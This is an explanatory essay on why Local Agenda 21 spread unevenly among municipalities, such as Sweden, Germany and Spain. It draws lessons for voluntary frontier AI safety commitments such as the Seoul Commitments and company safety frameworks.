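# Why Local Agenda 21 Spread Unevenly, and What That Says About Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

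## What were municipalities asked to do, and what do AI developers promise?

Local Agenda 21 was an international programme of the 1990s and 2000s in which towns, cities and counties worked with their residents to write their own long-term plans for sustainable development. Sustainable development means meeting people's needs today without leaving later generations unable to meet theirs. The programme was named after Agenda 21, a non-binding action plan that 178 governments adopted in June 1992 at the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development in Rio de Janeiro (the Rio Earth Summit). Participation was voluntary, and by 2002 some 6,400 municipalities had taken part, most of them in Europe.

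Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In voluntary AI safety commitments, they promise to test their models for severe risks and to hold back any they cannot make safe enough. The best-known set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

Local Agenda 21 and AI safety commitments are three decades apart and deal with very different subjects, but both call for action without penalizing those who don't act. That leaves open who will sign and who will do the work afterward. Local Agenda 21 is useful as evidence partly because it is over. *The Lifecycle of a Voluntary Policy Innovation* (Pinto, Macedo and colleagues, 2015) traces it in Portugal from the first adopter to the point where no new ones joined. The oldest AI safety framework dates only from September 2023.

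### Chapter 28 and the five steps

Agenda 21 was a statement of intent, and the governments that adopted it took on no duty that a court could enforce. Because it was not a treaty, the United States Senate, for example, never voted on it. National governments adopted the document in Rio, but much of the work it called for fell to local councils, which had not signed anything.

The United Nations' *Agenda 21, Chapter 28* states that many environmental and development problems have local roots, and that local authorities run infrastructure, oversee planning and set local environmental rules. It therefore set a target that by 1996 most local authorities in each country "should have undertaken a consultative process" and reached a consensus with their residents on a plan. A later paragraph, which gives no deadline, says every local authority should talk with its citizens, local organisations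 and businesses and adopt "a local Agenda 21". The chapter does not specify what a plan had to contain or who would check it. Its only cost estimate, about $1 million a year, was for international secretariat services, and it does not estimate what municipalities would have to spend.

The idea had come from an association of local governments, the International Council for Local Environmental Initiatives (ICLEI), which developed it in 1990, the year ICLEI was founded. In January 1991 ICLEI took it to Maurice Strong, the secretary-general of the Rio conference, and with his team's support it became Chapter 28. This history comes from Jeb Brugmann's *Locating the 'Local Agenda'*, and it is an insider's account, since Brugmann was ICLEI's first secretary-general. He stresses that ICLEI drew on planning already under way in places such as Hamilton-Wentworth, a Canadian region with a declining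 manufacturing sector, which in 1989 had set out to tie its budget decisions to its policy goals. By his account, the founders cared less about being green than about giving localities more control over their development.

ICLEI then became the programme's main promoter. From 1994 it helped to set up national campaigns to get municipalities started. It also wrote a manual, *The Local Agenda 21 Planning Guide*, which the Canadian research agency IDRC published in 1996, the year by which most plans were supposed to exist.

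What a municipality did in practice usually followed five steps, a sequence that Pinto and colleagues describe as "classic—but not standardized":

1. Political commitment. The council resolves to take part, sets aside staff and money, and brings in residents, businesses and associations.
2. Baseline review. The municipality writes a report on how sustainable the place is now.
3. Local action plan. The participants set targets and choose the actions that should reach them.
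4. Implementation. The municipality and its partners carry out those actions.
5. Evaluation and reporting. The municipality checks the results at regular intervals and reports on them.

The order of these steps could change. The *Guia Implementacao Carta de Aalborg* (2017), a handbook for a later set of European local sustainability pledges called the Aalborg Commitments, puts political commitment after the baseline review and the setting of targets in its contents. A council vote is stronger evidence of commitment when the targets are already on paper, because councillors then know what they are taking on and are not just endorsing an intention.

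The plans could be modest. Brugmann gives Betim, in Brazil, as a very typical case. The process there centred on Citrolândia, a poor district that still carried the stigma of its past as a leper colony and had no recreational space. The project turned the riverfront into a recreation area with more than 3,000 square metres of paving, 35 streetlights, benches and chess tables, and a local group continued to check the river's water quality. Little of this would look to an outsider like the local part of a United Nations plan, and Brugmann thinks it did not need to.

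### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and decide what to do about them. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

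Most of them centre on a conditional rule. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, called a capability threshold, and states which safeguards must be in place once a model has it. In an invented example, a company fears that its next model could help amateurs make biological weapons. Its framework sets the threshold at the point where people with an undergraduate science degree plan the production of a known pathogen markedly better with the model than similar people do with only a search engine. Before release, the company gives a harmless stand-in for the task to two groups of volunteers, one with the model and one with only a search engine. If the group with the model does markedly better, the company cannot release it until it has built filters that block such help and outside testers have tried and failed to get round them.

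Real thresholds read much like this, but they differ in what the company compares the model with. In the versions that METR collected, OpenAI measured a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind used a baseline without generative AI. The baseline matters because a company that compared each new model with whatever was already on the market could find only a small difference every time, even as the total help available kept growing.

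In the rest of a framework, companies describe how they will protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. They also say when they will test the model, and some promise to test thoroughly enough to bring out everything it can do, since a half-hearted test will miss a dangerous ability. They name who oversees this work, inside or outside the company, and explain how the policy may change. They may also state the conditions under which they would stop deploying or developing a model.

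All twelve frameworks had safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates, but only nine had capability thresholds and eight had a condition for halting development.

### The promises made in Seoul

The Seoul Commitments turned what a few companies had been doing on their own into a common pledge. The UK and South Korean governments secured the agreement and announced it on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The full text is available in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

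The promise with a deadline is to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In that framework, the company must set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", explain how it arrived at them, and check whether its models have crossed them or are getting close. The most serious promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot bring the risk back below the threshold.

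These promises leave companies considerable discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government and other trusted parties "as appropriate". It may later change its approach if it publicly explains the change. It may also withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, though it should still share the details with trusted bodies such as its government. However, the text ends with the condition that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. A company whose threshold is too vague to test has not met that condition, whatever else it has published.

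Few people at the time thought the pledge was enough. In the UK government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge and said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

### The two requests side by side

| | Local Agenda 21 | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The governments at Rio, on a proposal from ICLEI | The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea |
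| Who adopts | Municipal councils, one at a time, after the summit | AI companies, by agreeing to the text themselves |
| What is promised | To consult residents and agree on a local plan, with its content left open | To publish a safety framework, define intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model that stays above that level |
| By when | 1996, for most local authorities in each country | The French summit of February 2025 for the framework; no end date for the rest |
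| What follows from doing nothing | No penalty | No penalty in the text; a California law now requires large developers to publish a framework |

The 1996 target applied to most authorities in a country, so no single council could miss it, whereas the Seoul deadline applies to each named signatory. Anyone can check whether a given company had published by February 2025.

Doing nothing also means something different in each case. A council that ignored Chapter 28 had made no promise to break, so it is comparable to an AI company that never signed. A company that signed and then published nothing broke its promise, and is comparable to a council that passed its resolution and then did nothing more. Comparing councils that never joined with companies that defaulted would confuse two kinds of inaction that may well have different causes.

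The promises also differ in when they require action. A municipality that takes part has work to do at once, such as calling meetings and writing a report. The promise to stop, made in Seoul, applies only if a model crosses a threshold and the safeguards prove inadequate. A company could keep that promise for years without doing anything visible, and outsiders could not be sure that it would still do so when stopping became expensive.

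AI safety commitments are beginning to carry penalties. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage METR reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, though the company still writes the content. US federal policy still relies on promises. In September 2026, six companies and the White House agreed on a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a plan built on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes the plan as a continuation of self-regulation. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters that the companies would be "policing each other".

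### Adoption and implementation

Adoption is the formal decision to take part, made through a council resolution or through a company's signature or published framework. Implementation is carrying out what the council or company adopted. The two need separate measures because they take different amounts of effort and money and may have different causes. A mayor who wants the town on an international list needs one council vote. Carrying out the plan takes years of staff time and money, and perhaps the support of a successor from another party.

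The 2002 world survey shows that a municipality could adopt Local Agenda 21 without yet having a plan. *Local Governments' Response to Agenda 21* (Alebon and Klinsky, 2002) presents the results for ICLEI, which had identified most of the participating municipalities by asking associations of local governments. This gave ICLEI little more than a count of adopters. To learn what they had done, it relied on questionnaires from 633 local authorities. Of these, 61% had an action plan and 59% had made the process part of the municipal system. Nearly four in ten had yet to produce the plan that the process was meant to deliver, though some had presumably only just begun. The true share with a plan may also have been lower than 61%, since a municipality with nothing to report has little reason to fill in a questionnaire.

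Pinto and colleagues distrust such self-reports for two further reasons: officials misunderstand what a Local Agenda 21 is, and they tend to give the answer that makes them look good. For their study of Portugal's 308 municipalities, they instead searched municipal websites, the press, baseline reports, action plans and financial reports. They recorded the year of adoption separately from the step each municipality had reached. They counted any plan that covered social, environmental and economic matters, whatever its name, and excluded purely environmental plans even when these were called Local Agenda 21s.

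That last rule guards against relabelling work already under way as the result of a new commitment. In 2001 the OECD's development committee, made up of rich countries, warned that some Local Agenda 21s might be "conventional plans renamed". Brugmann quotes the remark with irritation and replies that the committee used the faults of a minority to belittle the majority. He may be right about the proportions, but a council can pass both tests by adopting a renamed plan and carrying it out, even if the town ends up no different from what it would have been anyway.

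With AI developers, the gap can be in the document itself. A company that publishes a framework has met the Seoul promise that had a deadline, yet a third of the frameworks that METR compared had no condition for halting development. Even when a framework has one, its text doesn't show whether the company ran the tests before release or what it did about a bad result. That evidence has to come from test reports, release dates, and people who can see inside the company.

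## How uneven was the uptake of Local Agenda 21?

ICLEI twice tried to count the municipalities taking part in Local Agenda 21. In 1997 it reported 1,812 processes in 64 countries, where a process is one municipality's Local Agenda 21 at any stage. It gathered answers for a second survey from November 2000 to December 2001 and counted 6,416 processes in 113 countries.

| Region | Processes, 2002 survey | Countries | Share of world total |
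|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 5,292 | 36 | 82% |
| Asia-Pacific | 674 | 17 | 11% |
| Africa | 151 | 28 | 2% |
| Latin America | 119 | 17 | 2% |
| North America | 101 | 2 | 2% |
| Middle East | 79 | 13 | 1% |

A few countries had most of these processes. In Alebon and Klinsky's country list, Germany has 2,042, nearly a third of the world total, and eight western European countries together have two thirds. Turkey has 50 of the 79 in the Middle East. Twenty of the 113 countries had only one process each, so Argentina and Pakistan, for example, each count as participants because of a single municipality.

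Rich countries dominated from the start. In 1997 they had 90% of all Local Agenda 21 processes, according to *20 years of Local Agenda 21* (Rok and Kuhn, 2012), a retrospective written for ICLEI. By the second survey their share had slipped to 84%. The number of processes in poorer countries had grown from about 180 to 1,016, but that was still only half as many as in Germany.

### How ICLEI arrived at its totals

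Rok and Kuhn explain that, for the first survey, ICLEI left out municipalities that had held only one round of consultation, had not involved a range of groups, or were only carrying out tasks assigned by the state. ICLEI sent one questionnaire to national governments and associations of local governments, and another to its own member municipalities.

The second survey had a similar design. The full report is ICLEI's *第2回ローカルアジェンダ21調査報告書* (2002), the Japanese edition of the *Second Local Agenda 21 Survey*. It attributes 5,853 of the 6,416 processes to the questionnaire that 146 associations filled in. The other 563 match the number of responding municipalities that met ICLEI's criteria (89% of 633).

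Associations were a sensible choice, since no one else had an overview of a whole country. But 92% of those that answered were promoting Local Agenda 21 in some way, which gave them a reason to prefer a high figure. ICLEI checked their answers by interviewing respondents, comparing other reports and consulting country experts. Totals could also be too low. Alebon and Klinsky thought the Middle Eastern total probably was, because so little information had come in.

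Countries also differed in what they counted as a process. The German figure is a tally of council resolutions, so it includes councils that voted and did nothing more. In North America, municipalities seldom used the name Local Agenda 21, and ICLEI included what they called sustainable or livable community planning. An American town was therefore counted only if somebody recognised its planning as equivalent. *Implantación de la Agenda 21 Local en Europa* (Aguado Moralejo, Echebarria Miguel and Barrutia Legarreta, 2007) reports that many national governments treated any measure that improved the environment as Local Agenda 21.

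The summary report leaves out the most important qualification, which is that only 44% of the 6,416 municipalities were running a programme. The rest had made a commitment and gone no further. That leaves about 2,800 active municipalities, though this is the associations' estimate and ICLEI thought it might have missed some.

Even so, it makes the growth since 1997 hard to judge. The reported number of processes rose to three and a half times its 1997 level in five years. If the 1,812 processes of 1997 were all under way, as ICLEI's criteria required, the like-for-like number rose to nearer one and a half times that level. The real increase was probably somewhere in between, since some of the 1997 entries may also have been little more than commitments.

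The 44% is also hard to reconcile with the finding that 61% of municipalities had an action plan. In its conclusions, ICLEI applies the 61% to all 6,416 processes. That cannot be right if the 44% is even roughly correct, because a municipality counted as active once it was consulting its residents, well before it had a plan. The 61% comes from a questionnaire, and the mix of municipalities that answered it probably explains the discrepancy. Of the answers ICLEI analysed, 325 came from Asia-Pacific, mainly Japan and South Korea, and only 127 from Europe, where most of the processes were. ICLEI acknowledged that it could not establish the size of its sample and that the answers could not support strict statistical analysis.

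### Shares of all municipalities

Even a perfect count would mislead, because countries have very different numbers of municipalities. Sweden had 289 in 2001 and France more than 36,000. *Local Agenda 21 in Germany* (Kern, Koll and Schophaus, 2004) reports that Germany had 13,416 in 2002. Dividing ICLEI's counts by totals like these gives a very different ranking.

| Country | Processes, 2002 survey | Municipalities | Share taking part |
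|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 289 | 289 | 100% |
| United Kingdom | 425 | fewer than 500 | at least 85% |
| Germany | 2,042 | 13,416 | 15% |
| Portugal | 27 | 308 | 9% |
| Spain | 359 | about 8,100 | 4% |
| Japan | 110 | more than 3,000 | under 4% |
| France | 69 | more than 36,000 | 0.2% |

Germany had seven times as many processes as Sweden, but its municipalities participated at less than a sixth of the Swedish rate. Portugal had very few processes, but a Portuguese municipality was about twice as likely to take part as a Spanish one. The gap between Sweden and France is too wide for any plausible survey error to explain. Smaller differences, such as the one between Spain and Japan, mean little.

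The shares also depend on which total number of municipalities is used. ICLEI put Germany's share at 12%, which would imply more than 16,000 municipalities, so it may have used a total from before a series of mergers. Mergers can also raise a share even if no more councils adopt Local Agenda 21. In the eastern German state of Brandenburg, 51 municipalities had Local Agenda 21 resolutions in 2004. They made up 11.7% of the 436 municipalities that existed at the end of 2003, but would have been under 5% of the 1,092 that existed in 2002.

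The share of municipalities taking part also doesn't show what share of the population they covered. Japan's 110 processes covered few of its municipalities, but they included almost all the prefectures and large cities, where most of the population lived. The share of authorities is still the right measure of response, because every local authority was asked to act, but population would be a better measure of the programme's possible effect on energy use or waste.

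The same choice arises with AI developers. Whether sixteen signatories in Seoul is a large number depends on how many companies could have signed and how much of the most advanced AI development the signatories account for.

Sweden met Chapter 28's 1996 target, since all its municipalities had started a Local Agenda 21 by early that year. In the United Kingdom, most councils were involved by the middle of the decade, according to Aguado Moralejo and colleagues. Uptake in Norway rose quickly only after 1997, but a national survey in 2000 found close to 70% of its municipalities committed. In Denmark, a 2001 survey found that 75% of municipalities were working on a Local Agenda 21. Five years after the deadline, Germany, Spain and France were still far short of the target.

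Uptake was almost as uneven within Germany as it was across Europe. Kern and colleagues report that by July 2004, 66% of municipalities in the western state of Hesse had passed a Local Agenda 21 resolution, compared with less than 2% in Saxony-Anhalt in the east. The national average was about 15%.

### Pioneers, laggards and changes of rank

The political scientists William Lafferty, Katarina Eckerberg and Frans Coenen sorted twelve western European countries into four groups, according to when their municipalities started and how many processes they had. Kern and colleagues summarise the result:

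- Pioneers: Sweden, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands
- Adapters: Denmark, Finland and Norway
- Latecomers: Austria and Germany
- Laggards: Spain, Italy, Ireland and France

Aguado Moralejo and colleagues use a simpler version that combines the pioneers and adapters into one group and adds Portugal to the laggards. When researchers asked in 1997, more than half of Portuguese municipalities had not heard of Agenda 21.

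The groups describe the mid-1990s fairly well, but an early start did not always lead to wide participation. The Netherlands was a pioneer, yet ICLEI's second survey lists only 100 Dutch processes, about a fifth of the country's roughly 500 municipalities. That is not far above the share in Germany, a latecomer. The Dutch figure may be low partly because the Netherlands had already made sustainable development a national goal in 1988, and its national and local governments at first doubted that Local Agenda 21 would add anything to their existing environmental policies. A country with such policies can score lower in a count of new processes than one starting from nothing.

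The ranking later changed as some latecomers caught up and early leaders lost momentum. Germany, where very few municipalities had begun by 1996, went on to have more processes than any other country. Aguado Moralejo and colleagues saw fatigue among the pioneers and a strong push in the Mediterranean countries. In Sweden, politicians and citizens were losing interest, though some of the work continued under other names. Many British councils had sidelined the programme, and Norway had closed its national Local Agenda 21 secretariat. A running total of resolutions would not show these declines, because it records when councils start but not when they stop.

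Some of the evidence for the Mediterranean surge comes from signatures on the Aalborg Charter, a 1994 declaration in which European municipalities committed to sustainable development. Italian signatories rose from 50 in 1999 to more than 850 in 2003. Spanish signatories rose from about 60 in 1998 to almost 700 in 2003, according to *Local Agenda 21* (Echebarria, Barrutia and Aguado, 2004).

However, whether a municipality signed the charter is a poor guide to whether it had an Agenda 21 process. In January 2002, 300 municipalities in Catalonia had signed, but only 171 were involved in Agenda 21. In La Rioja, no municipality had signed by April 2003, although seven were already in a pilot project. Echebarria and colleagues report that signing the charter, or a similar regional pledge, was generally a condition for a subsidy, so some councils may have signed mainly for the money.

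Later counts suggest that the Spanish surge was still real. ICLEI's *Local sustainability enters the mainstream*, part of a 2012 study, puts Spain at 3,763 active processes, covering almost half its municipalities. That is ten times the number in the 2002 survey, and it puts Spain, which had lagged behind, well ahead of Germany. France had risen to almost 850 processes, but many of those belonged to regions, departments and groupings of communes. Even if each had belonged to a different commune, they would have covered little more than 2% of French communes.

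### The adoption curve

New policies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Adoption starts with a few places, climbs steeply, then levels off as willing adopters run out. Germany is a good place to look for this pattern because Kern and colleagues tracked council resolutions there from 1996 to 2004.

The first German Local Agenda 21 process began in October 1994 in Köpenick, a borough of Berlin. In autumn 1997, Germany still had fewer than 100 resolutions. Over the next five years the total rose to almost 2,400, an average of about nine new resolutions a week. Growth then nearly stopped, and by July 2004 the total was just under 2,500, including about 170 from counties. Kern and colleagues expected a complete standstill very soon.

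Much of the apparent worldwide boom came from Germany, which had many small municipalities and was in its period of fastest growth. ICLEI's total grew by about 4,600 between its two surveys. If Germany had fewer than 100 processes at the time of the first, it supplied roughly two fifths of the increase.

The level at which a curve flattens matters as much as its shape. Sweden's could go no higher once every municipality had joined. Germany's flattened with more than four fifths of municipalities still outside the programme, because no more councils were willing to join on the terms available. Spain's later growth suggests that a plateau at a low level may not be permanent, and that uptake may rise again if someone offers councils help or money.

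The number of participating councils would follow much the same S-shape whether councils were copying their neighbours or several state governments had begun to support them at about the same time, so the shape is not enough to determine why they joined. That requires comparing the councils that joined with those that did not.

Worldwide uptake cannot be traced reliably over time, because there were only two surveys and ICLEI did not carry out a third. By 2012 many municipalities had replaced their Local Agenda 21 with strategies under other names, and Rok and Kuhn doubted that a new count would be feasible or even useful. The *Local Sustainability 2012 study* (2012) gives a round figure of about ten thousand local governments that had at some point engaged their communities in such a process. Yet adding just the later increases in Spain and France to the second survey's total of 6,416 would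 give more than ten thousand. Either the round figure is too low, or the earlier total included municipalities that nobody would have counted ten years later.

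## Which municipalities acted without outside support?

In *The ISC framework*, Echebarria, Barrutia and Aguado (2009) explain why councils started a Local Agenda 21 by borrowing a model from marketing research on why customers take up new products. In this model, a council adopts when the benefits it sees exceed the costs and risks. They built the model from other researchers' country studies and their own work in Spain, and did not try to measure its parts.

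They present it in words and a diagram, but it reduces to a simple inequality. In notation that is not theirs, a council adopts when

B + S + N > C + R

- B is the benefit the council expects from a Local Agenda 21.
- S is the value that outside support adds, such as a subsidy or training.
- N is the value that comes from other municipalities having adopted.
- C is the cost in money and staff time, including whatever else the council could have done with them.
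- R is the weight the council gives to the risks.

All five are perceived values, so two similar towns can decide differently. N rises with the number of adopters, partly because a practice can become so common that a council without it looks negligent. For the first councils in a country that offers no help, S and N are both zero, so they act only if B alone outweighs C and R.

Echebarria and colleagues stress the risk that a council promises its residents a plan it cannot pay for, a point they take from their earlier study of the Basque Country, *Networking for Local Agenda 21 implementation* (Barrutia, Aguado and Echebarria, 2007). Working with residents made this risk hard to avoid. A council can quietly shelve a plan its own staff drafted, but residents who helped write one will notice if nothing happens. A plan can also leave some people worse off. Closing a shopping street to cars,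 for example, may please residents but anger shopkeepers. Researchers found councils keenly aware of such risks in both Spain and Sweden, whose municipalities have little else in common.

### Size and money

Echebarria and colleagues estimate that a Local Agenda 21 needs at least one full-time expert, plus money to draw up and carry out the plan. The expert's salary is much the same in a village as in a city. The average municipality in the European Union had 4,074 inhabitants, so one salary cost about 25 times as much per resident as in a city of 100,000. Swedish municipalities averaged 30,830 inhabitants, the most in the Nordic countries.

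The effect of size is clearest in the German figures. Kern and colleagues report that 99% of cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants had started a Local Agenda 21, as had 94% of those with more than 50,000. Among all German local authorities, including counties, the share was about 20%. The same pattern appears between states. Municipalities in North Rhine-Westphalia averaged 45,600 inhabitants, and more than 60% of them had passed a resolution. In Bavaria, the average was about 6,000 and the share around 30%. Rhineland-Palatinate, with an average of about 1,800, was near the bottom.

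However, Bavaria and Rhineland-Palatinate were among the leading states for the share of counties taking part. Kern and colleagues think counties become crucial where municipalities are small. If so, many municipalities in these states were too small to do the work, and people there were not necessarily less interested in the idea.

In the Spanish region of Andalusia, the municipalities that joined the first round of a regional support programme were larger on average than those that did not, partly because the programme was at first intended mainly for towns of more than 10,000 people. Llamas-Sánchez, Muñoz-Fernández and colleagues (2010), in *El papel de las ciudades en el desarrollo sostenible*, report that 111 of 770 municipalities joined that round. They held nearly 5 million of the region's 7.4 million people, which works out at about 45,000 inhabitants each, compared with fewer than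 4,000 in the municipalities that stayed out.

Many large European municipalities joined late or not at all, so size alone was not enough. Money seems to have mattered too. Kern and colleagues found that richer German cities were more likely to start. In an Italian survey that Echebarria and colleagues cite, lack of funding was the obstacle municipalities named most often, at 55%.

Berlin is an exception. Its economy was weak, with unemployment at 20.2% in 2003 against 11.7% in Germany as a whole. Yet all 23 of its boroughs passed Local Agenda 21 resolutions between October 1994 and June 1998. The city had a strong tradition of environmental and development groups, which did much of the early work. Federal employment money paid for coordinators only from 1997, after the first boroughs had begun. A council that lacks money can still adopt Local Agenda 21 if its residents are active.

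If participating councils also spend more on the environment, it is hard to tell whether they joined because they already had the money or found the money because they joined. *Waste Management in the Spanish Municipalities* (2018) describes environmental spending as a strong influence on carrying out a Local Agenda 21, but sets out to test the reverse, whether councils that had committed themselves backed this up in their waste budgets.

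### Autonomy and earlier environmental work

Several researchers attribute Sweden's high uptake partly to the legal, financial and political autonomy of its municipalities, because a council can promise only what it has the power to do. Echebarria and colleagues cite others who think the confidence a council gains from autonomy matters more than the powers themselves.

The British case suggests the opposite. Margaret Thatcher's governments had drastically restricted the powers of local councils. According to Kern and colleagues, councils used Local Agenda 21 to renew local democracy and regain some of their lost powers. Their weakness raised B in the inequality because the programme offered them a new role. Autonomy may therefore help councils act, but losing it may also motivate them to act. If so, a simple comparison of strong and weak councils will show little difference.

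Earlier environmental work makes adoption easier. Swedish municipalities had run projects in the 1960s, and Danish ones in the 1970s, that would have fitted within a Local Agenda 21. Municipalities with this experience already had some of the staff and contacts they needed.

They also had more existing work to relabel. In Berlin, many Agenda initiatives were existing activities under a new name. Relabelling brings C and R close to zero, because the council promises only what it is already doing. Earlier work may therefore predict adoption well but reveal little about where the programme made a difference.

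### Committed individuals and party

Case studies often credit one person. Echebarria and colleagues cite many towns where others saw the mayor as an entrepreneur with enough charisma and commitment to win people's support. *Determinants of Local Governments attitude towards Local Agenda 21* (Barrutia, Echebarria and Aguado-Moralejo, 2011) reports a survey in the Basque Country that supports this. Councils' attitudes to the programme depended partly on key individuals, on how open the council was to citizen participation, and on networks fostered by higher levels of government.

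*How to be Familiar with Local Agenda 21- Initiatives?* compares five Swiss processes and finds that different people drove them at different stages, so one enthusiast may not be enough to see a plan through. The enthusiast was usually not an outside campaigner, at least in Sweden, where no more than 9% of municipalities reported that the initiative lay with groups outside the municipal organisation.

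This evidence probably overstates the importance of individuals. Researchers who visit a successful town will usually find somebody who pushed for the plan. They have less reason to visit a town where an equally committed official pushed for a plan without success, so nobody knows how often that happens.

The evidence on party has a similar gap. In Italy, centre-left governments had promoted 72% of Local Agenda 21 processes, according to a 2005 study that Echebarria and colleagues cite. To tell whether party mattered, we would also need to know what share of municipalities the centre-left governed. If that share was also 72%, centre-left municipalities were no more likely than others to promote a process. Echebarria and colleagues also cite a Swedish finding that municipalities governed by socialists, alone or with the Greens, were more active than those under other parties. This comparison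 is more useful, but it does not isolate the effect of party, since municipalities that elect left-wing councils may also be larger or have more environmental groups.

### Trust

The council, businesses, associations and residents working on a plan might each wonder whether the others would do their part. *Trust, Cooperation, and Implementation of Sustainability Programs* (Owen and Videras, 2007) models this as a game between two parties, which could be a council and a business association.

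Committing to the plan costs each party c. If both commit, each gains b from the results. If only one does, the plan fails and there are no results. A party that commits also gets some satisfaction, g, from having done the right thing, whatever the other does. Owen and Videras assume that c is larger than either b or g, but smaller than the two together. Let p be the probability, in one party's eyes, that the other will keep its promise. Committing is then worthwhile if

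p(b + g − c) + (1 − p)(g − c) > 0

which simplifies to

p > (c − g) / b

Suppose the cost c is 10, b is 8 and g is 4. Each party must then be more than 75% confident in the other. If the cost falls to 9, about 63% is enough. The model also includes opportunists, who get no satisfaction from taking part and never commit. If they make up a tenth of the population, the confidence needed at the original cost rises from 75% to 83%.

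To test the idea, Owen and Videras compared 67 countries, using counts of Local Agenda 21 processes from 1996 and 2001. They measured trust by the share of people who told the World Values Survey that most people can be trusted. In 2001 this share ranged from 8% in Tanzania, Uganda and the Philippines to 64% in Sweden and Denmark. Among countries above about 26%, those with more trust had more processes per million inhabitants, after allowing for income and other differences. Richer countries and those with more international non-governmental organisations also had more processes.

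The threshold is the weakest part of this. It disappears when Owen and Videras leave out Luxembourg, Iceland, Denmark and Sweden, the countries with the most processes per head. Their curve is also U-shaped, so below 26% trust, more trust goes with fewer processes. The model does not predict this decline, because it implies that nobody cooperates below some level of trust and that a little more trust there should make no difference. The published version, *Trust, cooperation, and implementation of sustainability programs* (Owen and Videras, 2008), covers about 66 countries and reports in its summary only that higher trust goes with more adoption.

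Counting processes per million inhabitants causes another problem, because the result depends on how small a country's municipalities are as well as how willing they are to join. Swedish municipalities average 30,830 inhabitants, so Sweden could have no more than about 32 processes per million people even if every municipality took part. A country with municipalities of average European size would reach the same figure if only 13% of them took part.

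Federal countries had fewer Local Agenda 21 processes than others. Owen and Videras tentatively suggest that these processes fill a gap where local governments are weak, which would fit the British case. But federalism concerns the powers of states and provinces, and those governments can leave their municipalities strong or weak.

Owen and Videras warn that national averages cannot support firm conclusions about why particular localities adopt Local Agenda 21. *Factors Affecting the Attitude of Local Authorities towards Local Agenda 21* (Echebarria and Barrutia, 2013) found that trust seemed to matter less to those attitudes than earlier expertise, practical benefits and the chance to learn. The two results can both be right, since a general trust in strangers may help a community work together without affecting an official's opinion of the programme.

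### Surveys of municipalities

Data on individual municipalities should answer this question better than national averages. In *Determinant factors in the degree of implementation of Local Agenda 21*, Garcia-Sanchez and Prado-Lorenzo (2008) examined how far European municipalities had implemented the programme and what explained the differences. They found that the key factors were what they call productive and organisational aspects. Promotion by higher levels of government was extremely effective, and political factors mattered little.

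A year earlier, the same two researchers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about higher government. In *The effect of Participation in the Development of Local Agenda 21*, Prado Lorenzo and Garcia Sanchez (2007) reported that promotion by the European Union, the state and other such bodies was "of little relevance", but that participation by citizens and the involvement of several municipal departments helped. Because the same team reached such different answers, neither deserves much weight without other evidence.

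A third study, *Efecto de las estructuras organizativa y política del gobierno municipal* (2009), shows how difficult it is to survey councils. Prado Lorenzo and García Sánchez sent questionnaires to 928 of the 2,277 municipalities that had signed the Aalborg Charter by April 2005. Only 107 replied, more than half of them Spanish or Italian, and 97 gave usable answers. They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate effect of each factor, to explain how councils informed and involved their residents.

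Population, location and main industry accounted for 7% of the variation in citizen participation. Adding a rating of how well the council's organisation suited the task raised this to 15%, and adding political factors raised it to 23%. Left-wing councils made more use of participation. Leadership by the mayor made a clear difference only to the use of round tables on particular topics, a smaller role than charismatic mayors had in the case studies.

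Population had no detectable effect on overall participation. Size may affect whether a council starts Local Agenda 21 more than how well it involves residents afterwards, but 97 replies are too few to be sure.

*Factors affecting institutional change* (Llamas-Sanchez, Garcia-Morales and Martin-Tapia, 2013) surveyed Spanish councils that had implemented a Local Agenda 21 and compared those that had gone far with those that had made moderate progress. It found that some institutional factors helped to explain the difference. These are pressures on a council such as rules, professional norms and the example of similar organisations, and they come close to N in the inequality. One official from each council judged both the causes and the results, but the researchers checked whether this had distorted the answers and found no sign that it had. *The local agenda 21 in Andalusia, Spain*, by Llamas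 Sánchez, Muñoz-Fernández and Maraver Tarifa, presents thirteen case studies that also point to institutional pressures, along with a council's culture and its openness to change.

But these Spanish studies, like the 2009 survey, covered only councils that had already committed. They can help explain why some went further than others. Explaining why councils joined would require comparing them with councils that did not.

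### Capable municipalities that stayed out

Local Agenda 21 did not spread widely in Switzerland or Austria, although Echebarria and colleagues consider that both countries met many of the local conditions for adoption. They report that a 2005 comparison by the Swiss Federal Office for Spatial Development put both in the lowest group, where fewer than 11% of municipalities had begun the programme. They conclude that municipalities with the right profile are too rare for a programme to spread widely without support from higher government.

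That is plausible, but this is not a clean test. Many Swiss and Austrian municipalities have only a few thousand inhabitants, so judged by size they were not especially capable. Without a separate measure of B, the inequality also fits almost any result. If a rich and experienced council stays out, one can always say it saw too little benefit.

The timing of adoption in Germany is better evidence. Very few German municipalities had begun by 1996, and the country had no specialised transfer institutions, the bodies that spread know-how about the programme, before that year. Large cities did not suddenly gain money and staff in the late 1990s. The 99% figure for large cities dates from 2004, after years of support from some of the states, so it does not show what share would have acted alone. Some of the delay may have had other causes, since councils also needed time to hear about the idea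 and see it work elsewhere.

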